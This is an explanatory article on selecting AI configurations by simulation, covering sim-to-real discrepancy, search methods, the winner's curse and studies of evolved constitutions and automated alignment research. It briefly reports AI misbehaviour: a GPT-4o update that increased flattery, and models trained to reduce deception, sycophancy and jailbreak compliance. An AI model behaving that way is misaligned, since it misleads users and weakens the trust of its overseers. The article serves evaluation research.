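# Choosing AI Configurations with Imperfect Simulators and Detecting When the Simulator Is Wrong

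## What does it mean to choose an AI configuration by simulation?

AI developers have to choose many settings before releasing a system, and they seldom have a formula for choosing them. A common method is to test several candidate configurations in a simulation, score each one, and release the one that scores best. For example, a customer-service model might talk to simulated customers, a robot arm might move inside a physics program, or a ranking system might reorder last month's searches. Developers who do this assume that the candidate with the best score will also perform best in actual use. That assumption can fail even when the simulation is fairly accurate, and it can hold when the simulation is poor.

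### Configurations and real trials

A configuration, written θ (theta), is one complete choice of the settings being compared. Some settings affect training, such as the weight given to each reward signal, the share of the data that is code or dialogue, and the written principles a grading model applies to answers. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, from May 2025, describes a choice of this kind that went wrong. An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on user feedback, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the primary signal, which had kept flattery in check. Offline evaluations of the update had generally looked good.

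Other settings take effect only when the model is in use. They include the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), the tools the model may call, and the threshold at which it passes a case to a person. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added an instruction to a system prompt to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code the models wrote, and the company removed it four days later. It was one of several changes behind a decline that users of the coding assistant Claude Code reported that spring. Internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the decline.

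Testing every candidate configuration for real is too expensive for large training runs. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that predict how fast a model will train under different ways of splitting the work among processors. To justify prediction over real trials, it cites the official training of DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at two dollars an hour. Robot experiments cost less, but they can damage equipment. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) lists experts' time and equipment wear among the costs of real experiments, and a control policy that exploits a faulty physics model can break the robot.

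Testing configurations on a running business also risks losses that can't be recovered. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) points out that the real system runs only once, so the operator can't rerun it under another policy to make up what a poor choice lost. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator by this difference, as software in which actions have no real-world cost. A researcher can try a catastrophic configuration in a simulator, then reset the program and discard the result, which is impossible with a real water-treatment plant.

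### What a simulator consists of

Vandergrift and colleagues use "simulator" to mean a program that imitates an environment. For choosing a configuration, the word has to cover everything that stands in for reality between the configuration and its score: the inputs or users, the environment with its tools, and the scorer. Each can be wrong in a different way.

A language model often plays the users in a simulation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated text environments, warns that models prompted for this role tend to be too cooperative, polite and forgiving. For example, if an assistant asks six questions before doing anything, a simulated customer like this will answer all six, while a real customer may leave after the third.

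The environment is whatever the system acts on, such as web pages, files, a booking database or a road. A language model may also generate the environment's replies, and Li and colleagues describe how these replies diverge from what any real system would return once the agent reaches situations missing from the simulator's training data. A simpler error would be a refund tool that always works in the simulator but times out on one call in twenty in the real shop.

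The scorer turns what happened in a conversation into a number. It can be wrong even when the other parts reproduced the conversation perfectly. For example, a language model acting as judge may mark a complaint as resolved because the assistant politely said it was. Li and colleagues regard such judges as simulators too, since they only imitate the quantity they are supposed to measure. A score may therefore rise because the assistant's responses better match what the judge rewards, even if users are no better served.

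Errors in different parts of the simulator can also cancel. If the simulated customers are too easy and the judge is too strict, one configuration may get a believable average score, while another gets a badly inflated one if it writes in a style the judge likes. A believable average is therefore weak evidence that the parts are right.

### Score, value and discrepancy

Let S(θ) be the simulated score of a configuration, meaning its average result over endlessly many runs in the simulator, and let V(θ) be its real value, the expected result of the same configuration in actual use. Both have to measure the same thing in the same units, say the percentage of cases resolved, or subtracting one from the other means nothing. The discrepancy is

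δ(θ) = S(θ) − V(θ)

and it is positive when the simulated score is too high. Roboticists speak of the sim-to-real gap or the reality gap; *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) uses the term for just this difference in performance between a simulation and the real device. Statisticians have a close relative with the opposite sign. In the framework that Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published in 2001, a real measurement equals the computer model's prediction plus a discrepancy plus measurement noise, as Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, sets out. Discrepancy there is reality minus model, and θ usually denotes the parameters of the model and not a configuration that someone wants to choose.

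For any two configurations, the definition gives

S(θ₁) − S(θ₂) = [V(θ₁) − V(θ₂)] + [δ(θ₁) − δ(θ₂)]

If the discrepancy is the same for every configuration, the bracketed discrepancies cancel and the simulated difference equals the real one. Because every score is too high by the same amount, the developer overestimates how well the configurations will perform but still chooses the right one.

Usually, though, the discrepancy depends on the configuration, because the simulator's flaws affect some configurations more than others. Suppose one prompt makes the assistant ask several questions before it acts, while another makes it act at once. If the simulated customers are too cooperative, they raise the first prompt's score and barely change the second's. If the first prompt is actually worse, but by less than this added advantage, it wins in simulation. A discrepancy that varies does not always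 change the ranking. A simulator that halved all real differences would have a different discrepancy for every configuration that differs in real value, but would still rank them in the correct order.

### What a wrong choice can cost

Write θ̂ ("theta-hat") for the configuration with the highest simulated score and θ* ("theta-star") for the one with the highest real value. The real loss from trusting the simulator is V(θ*) − V(θ̂). Since V(θ) = S(θ) − δ(θ),

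V(θ*) − V(θ̂) = [S(θ*) − S(θ̂)] + [δ(θ̂) − δ(θ*)]

The bracket with the scores cannot be positive, because no configuration scores higher than θ̂. Leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger, so

V(θ*) − V(θ̂) ≤ δ(θ̂) − δ(θ*)

The loss is at most the discrepancy of the simulator's winner minus that of the truly best configuration, where discrepancy is how much the simulator overrates a configuration. Since the loss cannot be negative, the winner's discrepancy is always at least as large as the best configuration's.

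In an invented example that assigns numbers to the symbols, a company compares five configurations of a customer-service assistant. It knows both success rates for each configuration, which a real company could not.

| Configuration | Simulated success, S | Real success, V | Discrepancy, δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| B | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| C | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| D | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
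| E | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

B scores highest in simulation, so the company chooses it and gets 65%. The best configuration, A, would have given 72%, so the real loss is 7 points. The bound is 21 − 8 = 13 points. It exceeds the loss by 6 points because the derivation left out the bracketed term, which is B's simulated lead over A, 86 − 80.

A rival is better than the winner in reality only if the winner's extra discrepancy exceeds its simulated lead over that rival. B's discrepancy is 13 points larger than A's, but its simulated lead over A is only 6 points, so A is really better. C has the same discrepancy as A, but B leads C by 16 points in the simulator, so B is really better than C, by 65% to 62%.

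In practice, nobody has the last two columns. A developer who tries only the winner for real learns that B falls 21 points short of its simulated score. That doesn't show whether B was the right choice, because if all five had fallen short by 21 points, it would have been. The developer also needs δ(θ*), which has to come from real trials of other configurations or from some assumption about how far discrepancies can differ. If the company knew only that all five discrepancies lie between 5 and 21 points, it could still conclude that its loss is at most 16 points.

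A developer can score all the candidates if there are five, but needs a search algorithm to choose which to try if there are thousands. The bound holds in either case, provided that the chosen configuration scores at least as high in the simulator as the truly best one would have. The loss goes by several names. Muratore and colleagues call it the optimality gap, although they average it over a family of randomised physics models rather than measuring it in reality. Dong and colleagues call it regret and define it as the percentage by which a training step takes longer under the chosen configuration than under the fastest one available.

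### Fidelity and validity

A more realistic simulator can make a worse choice because, as the bound suggests, the choice depends on how the simulator's errors differ between configurations. Suppose we compare only A and B, whose real values are 72% and 65%. A crude simulator that overstates both by 21 points gives 93% and 86%, so it correctly picks A. A refined simulator that gets A exactly right but overstates B by 8 points gives 72% and 73%, so it wrongly picks B, even though its estimates are much closer to the real values.

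Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces real inputs, behaviour and outcomes. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) treats it as a degree of similarity between the simulated system and the real one. It is awkward to express as a single number, and *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) argues that numerical accuracy alone should not determine fidelity. A simulator is valid if it supports the particular decision someone wants to make with it. The US Department of Defense has long linked the two ideas by defining validation in terms of how accurately a model represents the world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model", as quoted in *A Family of Simulation Criteria to Guide DEVS Models Validation* (2014).

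Higher fidelity often helps, but it has to be fidelity in the respect that matters to the decision. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, notes that a more lifelike cab and screen do not by themselves make a driving-simulator study's conclusions carry over to the road. That depends on what the researchers measure. Lifelike output is even more tempting to trust in world models, which are learned programs that generate what would happen next after an action, often as convincing video. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that image quality is the wrong thing to certify if the purpose is to judge a driving policy. The simulated road has to respond to the policy's actions as a real road would, including actions that human drivers rarely took in the training data. The paper calls for developers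 to declare the intended use first and then show that the fidelity is sufficient for it.

One can go further and drop resemblance as a goal. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) proposes adjusting a simulator's parameters so that the policy learned in it performs as well as possible in the real world, whether or not the simulator mimics real dynamics. But a simulator that is valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. The crude simulator above is valid for choosing between A and B but useless for deciding whether either meets a minimum of 80% before release, since both pass in simulation and neither does in reality.

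### Noise and mismatch

S(θ) is an average over infinitely many runs, but a developer can only estimate it from a finite number. A hundred simulated conversations with B might give 83 successes or 89. For a success rate p and n independent runs, the typical size of this sampling error (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 runs, that is about 3.5 points for B. With 100 runs each, the standard error of B's lead over A is about 5.3 points, nearly as large as the 6-point lead. A would therefore come out ahead by chance in a little more than one comparison in ten. With 10,000 runs each, the standard error of the lead shrinks to about half a point, and A practically never comes out ahead.

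In this example, the extra runs do harm because they have removed the noise that gave the company its only chance of choosing A. The company is now almost certain of its choice and still loses 7 points.

The remaining problem is mismatch, a difference between simulator and reality large enough to change a conclusion drawn from the simulator. Running more simulations doesn't reduce it, because every run repeats the same over-cooperative customers. *On the Bayesian calibration of expensive computer models with input dependent parameters* (2017) uses one term for the random error of a simulator whose output varies from run to run and another for its systematic disagreement with the real process, and warns that carelessly omitting the second may mislead. Smyl adds that model error often has its own structure, unlike the bell-shaped scatter that people often assume for measurement errors. Mismatch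 can also arise through drift, when real users or systems change after someone has calibrated the simulator.

The two are easy to confuse because "more testing" can mean several things. Running the same hundred simulated customers again reduces only the variation between runs. Drawing new customers from the same simulator also reduces the risk that the first hundred were unusual. Neither helps if the simulator cannot produce the kind of customer who actually writes in. Learning about those customers takes real trials, which also have sampling noise. A hundred real conversations with B would still leave a typical error of almost 5 percentage points in the estimate of its real success rate.

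## How does a search find the best-scoring configuration?

A company that varies the wording of a prompt, the set of tools and several thresholds at once may have millions of possible configurations, but it can score only a few hundred of them. A search algorithm chooses which ones to try. It proposes a configuration, the simulator returns a score, and the algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next one.

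The main kinds of search differ in how they use past scores to choose the next configuration to try. All of them optimize the simulated score. Only searches that mix in some real trials, which a later section covers, take the real value V(θ) into account.

### Random search

The simplest method is to draw configurations at random from the allowed range, score each one and keep the best. No trial depends on the result of another, so a developer can run them all at the same time.

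The chance that at least one of n random draws lands in the best fraction q of the range is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% chance of hitting the top 5% takes 59 draws, and a 95% chance of hitting the top 1% takes 299. These numbers don't depend on how many settings there are or how the score varies with them. However, a configuration in the top 5% can score far below the best one if a few configurations are much better than the rest. The developer also needs to run each configuration in the simulator enough times to recognise a good one despite the noise in its score.

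### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search also starts with a random or hand-written set of configurations, but it builds on the ones that score well. In each round, it picks high-scoring configurations as parents, makes altered copies of them (mutations), scores the copies, and keeps the best of the old and new configurations. A search with 50 rounds of 20 new configurations needs 1,000 evaluations. Searches that make random changes usually need hundreds or thousands of evaluations, because most random changes don't help.

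The method only beats random search if a small change to a good configuration usually preserves most of what made it good. If changing one word of a prompt could turn the best score into the worst, altered copies would be no better than new random configurations. The method uses the score only to determine which configuration did better. It requires no formula for the score and no measure of distance between configurations, so it works on text and program code as well as on numbers. A common failure is that the whole population soon descends from one early success, and no small change to that configuration improves it further.

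### Bayesian optimisation

If each score requires a training run, a thousand evaluations may take too much compute. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials because it uses more computation to choose each one. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes the usual loop, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to calculate how useful it would be to test each untried configuration, tests the most promising one, and refits the model.

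The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown scores as jointly normal random quantities and assumes that similar configurations have similar scores. A function called the kernel expresses the assumption. A common choice is

k(θ, θ′) = v · exp(−r²/2)

where v is the variance of the scores before any testing, and r is the distance between the two configurations divided by a length scale. Configurations much less than one length scale apart have nearly the same score, while those several length scales apart reveal almost nothing about each other.

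Suppose the developer has measured scores y for some configurations. Let μ be the average score expected in advance, K the table of kernel values between the configurations already tried, **k** the list of kernel values between θ and each of them, and σ² the noise variance of a measured score. The model's prediction for θ then has the mean and variance

m(θ) = μ + **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

s²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

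where I is the identity matrix. The mean moves from μ towards the scores of nearby trials, and the variance shrinks close to them.

An acquisition function turns these predictions into a choice. The best known is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new score would beat the best score so far, b, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(θ) = (m(θ) − b) · Φ(z) + s(θ) · φ(z), with z = (m(θ) − b)/s(θ)

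Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The first term favours configurations with high predicted scores, and the second favours those with uncertain scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is choosing what share of its training data should be customer conversations, in steps of 20 percentage points. In simulation, a 20% share scored 70 and a 60% share scored 80. The company sets μ = 75, v = 100 and a length scale of 20 percentage points, and it ignores noise. An 80% share is one length scale from the 60% trial and three from the 20% trial, so the kernel values are 60.7 and 1.1. The two trials are two length scales apart, so their kernel value is 13.5. The formulas then give the 80% share a mean of 78.4 and a standard deviation of 7.9. With b = 80, z is −0.20 and the expected improvement is about 2.4 points.

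| Share of conversations | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.6 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 75.0 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 78.4 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 75.8 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The company trains its next model with a share of 80%, although the predicted score is slightly below the current best. A share of 100% comes close to being chosen because its score is very uncertain. A share of 40% lies between two known results, so its score is less uncertain. After scoring the new configuration, the company adds it to the data and repeats the calculation.

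Expected improvement is harder to justify when scores are noisy, since the best score so far may be a lucky one. With a hundred simulated conversations, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is more than the improvement the company hopes for. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) describes an alternative, the knowledge gradient, which chooses the trial with the largest expected increase in the model's highest predicted mean. It accounts for the noise and can recommend a configuration that nobody has tried.

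*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as best suited to evaluations that take minutes or hours and to fewer than 20 continuous settings. A typical search uses tens to a few hundred evaluations. To search with so few, the developer has to assume that the score changes fairly smoothly as the settings change and that the kernel describes how smoothly. That is reasonable for a data mixture but harder to justify for system prompts, because two prompts have no obvious distance between them.

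Some simulators are too slow even for this. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024) train small neural networks to imitate a simulator near the current configuration, then follow the slope of the imitation towards better settings. A learned policy determines when the imitation has become too unreliable and the real simulator has to run again. After training, the policy needed up to ten times fewer simulator calls than the alternatives, including Bayesian optimisation. Training the policy also takes computation, so it is worthwhile only for people who solve many similar problems, such as placing antennas in one building for several radio frequencies.

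### Search guided by a language model

The methods so far use a prompt's score, such as 62%, but no information about why it got that score. A language model can read the transcripts of failed cases, guess what went wrong, and write a specific correction. This is not strictly black-box search, because the proposals draw on more than the scores, but the search still uses the scores to choose which proposals to keep.

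Several tools combine this idea with the older methods. GEPA uses a language model to rewrite the prompt based on transcripts and feedback. It keeps prompts that score best on at least one case, as well as those with a high average, which preserves some variety. MIPROv2 uses a language model to write candidate instructions, collects worked examples from successful runs, and uses Bayesian optimisation to pick a combination of instructions and examples. Both can overstate how good the winning prompt is, as the next section explains. OpenEvolve is an open-source evolutionary program in which a language model writes the mutations.

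Informed edits succeed more often than random ones, so a search may need only tens or hundreds of candidates. But this works only if the cause of a failure is visible in the material the model reads and the model can propose a plausible fix. The model also tends to propose familiar solutions, so unusual ones may go untried.

### Evolving a constitution for a simulated society

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenEvolve to find a constitution, a prioritized list of plain-language rules, for a small simulated society. Six language-model agents in two teams move around a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns, gathering wood, stone and gems for two building projects. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two survive.

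The only objective was a Societal Stability Score, equal to 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict. Productivity is the share of the projects completed, survival is the share of agents left at the end, and conflict is the number of attacks and thefts, scaled to between 0 and 1. Negative scores count as zero, and the eliminations limit the maximum score to 0.6.

The search ran for 30 iterations with three separate populations of constitutions. In each iteration, the language model received a constitution from each population, along with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and wrote a new version. Each new constitution was scored with two simulations, so the search used about 180 simulations in total, which cost $50 to $100. Every five iterations, the best fifth of each population spread to a neighbouring one.

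The search began with rules that told agents to sabotage and hoard, which scored zero. The best score reached 0.254 at iteration 11, 0.517 at iteration 18 and 0.577 at iteration 23. The winner has seven rules:

1. Deposit needed resources immediately.
2. Keep contributions above the elimination threshold.
3. Gather needed resources when carrying none.
4. Move towards whatever the team lacks most.
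5. Give surplus resources to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast only after finding a tile with at least two needed resources.
7. Avoid aggression unless attacked.

Over ten runs, the winner averaged 0.556, compared with 0.249 for a human-written constitution that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 for one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. Most of the gain came from agents talking less. Messages and gifts made up 62.2% of actions under the human-written rules but 0.9% under the evolved ones. The comparison favours the evolved constitution because neither of the others was revised through trials in the game. Two of the winner's ten runs also came from the search itself. Those two averaged 0.577, but the paper gives 0.570 as the highest of the ten, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

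The separate populations may have helped less than the paper suggests. Two searches with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530, while three searches with one population reached 0.536, 0.364 and 0.255. The best single-population search beat the weaker three-population search, and five searches are too few to establish how much separate populations help.

Kumar and colleagues tested little outside the search setting. They repeated the same game and checked that the ranking held up when they changed the score's weights, but left transfer to other environments for future work. The rules are closely fitted to the game. For example, the second mentions eliminations every ten turns, and the seventh recommends avoiding conflict because doing so "protects score".

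*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), a follow-up by three members of the team, examines transfer. It compares evolved rules with deliberation, in which the agents start without rules and vote on their own amendments every ten turns. A control group has no constitution. The comparison uses a longer version of the grid game, a trading game and a public goods game. In the public goods game, each agent receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally.

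The public-goods search produced three rules: contribute all ten tokens, spend one token to punish anyone who gave less, and announce the intention to contribute. Niranjani and colleagues then applied the same rules with lower multipliers. The table gives stability scores averaged over ten runs.

| Game | No constitution | Deliberation | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 turns | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
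| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules clearly scored best in the grid game and in the original public goods game, but made no significant difference in trading. When the public goods game used a multiplier of 0.75, they dropped from best to worst. If all six agents contribute ten tokens at that multiplier, each gets back only 7.5, so they would do better contributing nothing. Deliberating agents could see the multiplier and adjust their rules to it.

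As the multiplier fell, the score of the evolved rules hardly changed, but the alternatives improved. Someone who retested only the winner under the new conditions would have had no reason to suspect that it was now the worst choice.

Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of evolution's advantage to punishment, and none of the 30 deliberation runs included a proposal to let agents pay to punish each other. But recorded spending on punishment was zero in every public-goods run, so if the rule helped, it did so as a threat that agents rarely or never carried out.

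### Automated alignment researchers

The second case is a search over training methods, a much larger space than seven written rules. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents train small open models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and a shared leaderboard, wrote a training program, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The search scored about 150 methods for each kind of misbehaviour.

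For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The objective was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. With three benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two and none on the third scores zero, below the 40% scored by a method that closes 40% on each.

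| Evaluation | Role in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks per failure | Scored the candidates; the agents tried to raise this score |
| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following | Disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability |
| One further safety benchmark per failure | Hidden from the agents; helped the researchers pick a method for further testing |
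| Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations | Held out from both the search and the final choice |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Tested whether the chosen method still worked |

The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. This is a fair test because the researchers did not use that benchmark to choose the leaderboard winner. They did use it to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri and on the larger models, taking the one that scored highest. In the Petri tests, the trained model misbehaved less than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

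The hidden benchmarks vary in how much they differ from the ones the agents worked on. For deception, the agents worked on three parts of the MASK benchmark, and the hidden test was a separate benchmark, DeceptionBench. For power seeking, the agents worked on some games from a collection, and the hidden test used other games from the same collection. The capability check could only detect drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more, so all ten winning methods passed it even though their instruction-following scores fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

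Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The agents had about 150 attempts, while the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

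Widening the objective made a large difference. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks the team had not worked on, the same winner widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three larger teams, each working on one jailbreak benchmark, also improved their own scores but on average barely changed scores on the others. The range of methods allowed also mattered. In a test on sycophancy, agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but were free to build their own data closed at most 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% for agents without the restriction. The restricted agents did worse even though they tried more methods.

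A higher score did not always mean better behaviour in the held-out conversations. For deception, Petri's misbehaviour rating (1 to 10) was 8.1 for a method near the bottom of the leaderboard, 5.4 for one near the middle, and 5.7 for the winner. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with most of the improvement in the lower half of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues rated only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether the benefit of a higher score stops near the middle or continues too slowly to detect.

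A later experiment used Petri scores as the search objective. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, testing more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Because the search selected for Petri scores, the 65% is not an independent check, unlike Petri's ratings in the main experiments. Even those ratings came from simulated conversations, and Chen and colleagues describe all their evaluations as proxies for how a model would behave in actual use.

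## Why does the winner's score overstate its worth?

Suppose for now that the simulator is faithful, so that S(θ) = V(θ) for every configuration. The developer can still only estimate S(θ), using a measured score Ŝ(θ) ("S-hat") from a limited number of runs. Each measured score is right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high because it usually reflects both a good configuration and runs that happened to go well.

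*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This effect is often called the winner's curse.

### The best of several noisy scores

Let θ̂ now be the configuration with the highest measured score, and let θ* be the truly best one. Then

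Ŝ(θ̂) − S(θ̂) ≥ Ŝ(θ̂) − S(θ*) ≥ Ŝ(θ*) − S(θ*)

The first step holds because no configuration is truly better than θ*, and the second because none measured higher than θ̂. θ* does not depend on the measured scores, so the error on the right averages zero. The winner's error, on the left, is at least as large, so it averages zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof.

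To find the size of the excess, suppose that K configurations have the same true score and that their measured scores have independent, normal errors with standard error σ. The chance that K standard normal errors all fall below x is Φ(x)ᴷ, so the largest of them has the average

κ(K) = ∫ x · K · Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

and the winner's score is too high by κ(K) · σ on average. The value of κ is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen.

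For example, suppose that 16 system prompts each have a true success rate of 60%, and a developer scores each on 100 simulated episodes. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points, so the best score is on average about 8.7 points too high, at nearly 69%. With 1,600 episodes per prompt, the standard error falls to 1.2 points and the excess to about 2.2. The excess grows slowly as candidates are added. With 150 equally good prompts, roughly the number of methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried for each kind of misbehaviour, the excess would be about 13 points at 100 episodes each.

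The excess shrinks if some configurations are clearly better than others, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports simulations of three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The excess is 0.85 standard errors if the values are equal, 0.54 if they are one standard error apart, and 0.21 if they are two apart. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases because of a simulation error, so the excess shrinks more slowly than that article reported.

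Luck shared by all configurations, such as an unusually easy set of simulated customers, does less harm, just as a shared discrepancy does. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount. The higher estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they always match, in which case the bias disappears.

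### A wrong score and a wrong choice

In the example with 16 equally good prompts, the developer loses nothing by choosing the winner, and only the expected success rate is wrong. When configurations differ in true value, luck can also lead the developer to choose the wrong one.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes overestimating the winner's performance from failing to choose the best configuration. Suppose the winner measured 69%, its true rate is 58%, and the best configuration would reach 61%. The score overstates the winner's performance by 11 points, and the winner performs 3 points worse than the best configuration. A developer can correct the 69% to 58% and still not know which configuration would have reached 61%.

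The best method depends on which error the developer wants to reduce. In simulated experiments, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value when the options were similar. Cross-fitting means choosing an option using one part of the data, measuring it on the rest, then swapping the parts and averaging the results. When the options were very different, the uncorrected score did best. To choose an option, they recommend picking the one with the highest average over all the data, because data held back for measurement can't help identify the best option.

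### Loops that reuse the same cases

Many automated searches repeat this selection dozens of times on one small set of cases, replacing the current configuration whenever a changed version scores higher. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied such loops with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, the model received the current instructions and four failures, then wrote four rewrites. The loop scored the rewrites on a fixed selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K).

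Hu and Tang model a single generation with fresh cases. Write Δₖ for the true gain of rewrite k over the incumbent and Δ̂ₖ for its measured gain. Then

Δ̂ₖ = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

All the rewrites share the error c, because the loop compares each of them with the same incumbent on the same cases. If the incumbent did unusually badly on those cases, every rewrite looks better than it is. The error ηₖ is specific to rewrite k. In the model, all these quantities are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of s for the true gains and e for the individual errors.

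Only the true gains and the individual errors affect which rewrite comes first. The winner's measured lead over the average of its generation is κ(K) · √(s² + e²) on average, and a fraction h = s²/(s² + e²) of the lead is real. The expected overstatement is the remainder:

(1 − h) · κ(K) · √(s² + e²)

If all the rewrites are equally good, s is zero and the formula becomes κ(K) · e, as in the example with 16 prompts. If s is 6 points, e is 8 points and there are four rewrites, the winner appears to lead by 10.3 points, of which only 3.7 are real.

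The overstatement is larger among the changes that a loop adopts, because the loop adopts only changes with a positive measured gain. If a rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent and the measured gain has a standard error of 5 points, the loop will still adopt it about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain is 7.6 points too high on average.

To test the model, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite from some loops on 600 held-out items. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the loop's one-sentence starting instruction. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. With 16 selection items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over its generation was real. The model predicted these fractions with an average error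 of 0.03 when it used the actual distribution of gains and 0.06 when it assumed a normal one.

The model was less reliable for individual settings in ordinary loops. For changes adopted in the first generation with 16 items, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, close to the observed 9.1. But it predicted 7.0 points on Banking77, where the observed value was 12.9, and 5.9 points for the smaller model on TREC, where the observed value was 1.9. These last two comparisons each rest on only four to six adopted changes.

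Hu and Tang then pre-registered a study, fixing the design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. The table shows averages over eight runs of the ordinary keep-if-better loop, in percentage points. The excess is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction.

| Model size and task | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 64 | Excess, 256 | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 64 | Real gain, 256 |
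|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the selection set, but only 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in every case except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but made no significant difference on GSM8K and no visible difference on Banking77. On Banking77, the loop with 16 items raised the selection score by 12.5 points but slightly lowered real accuracy.

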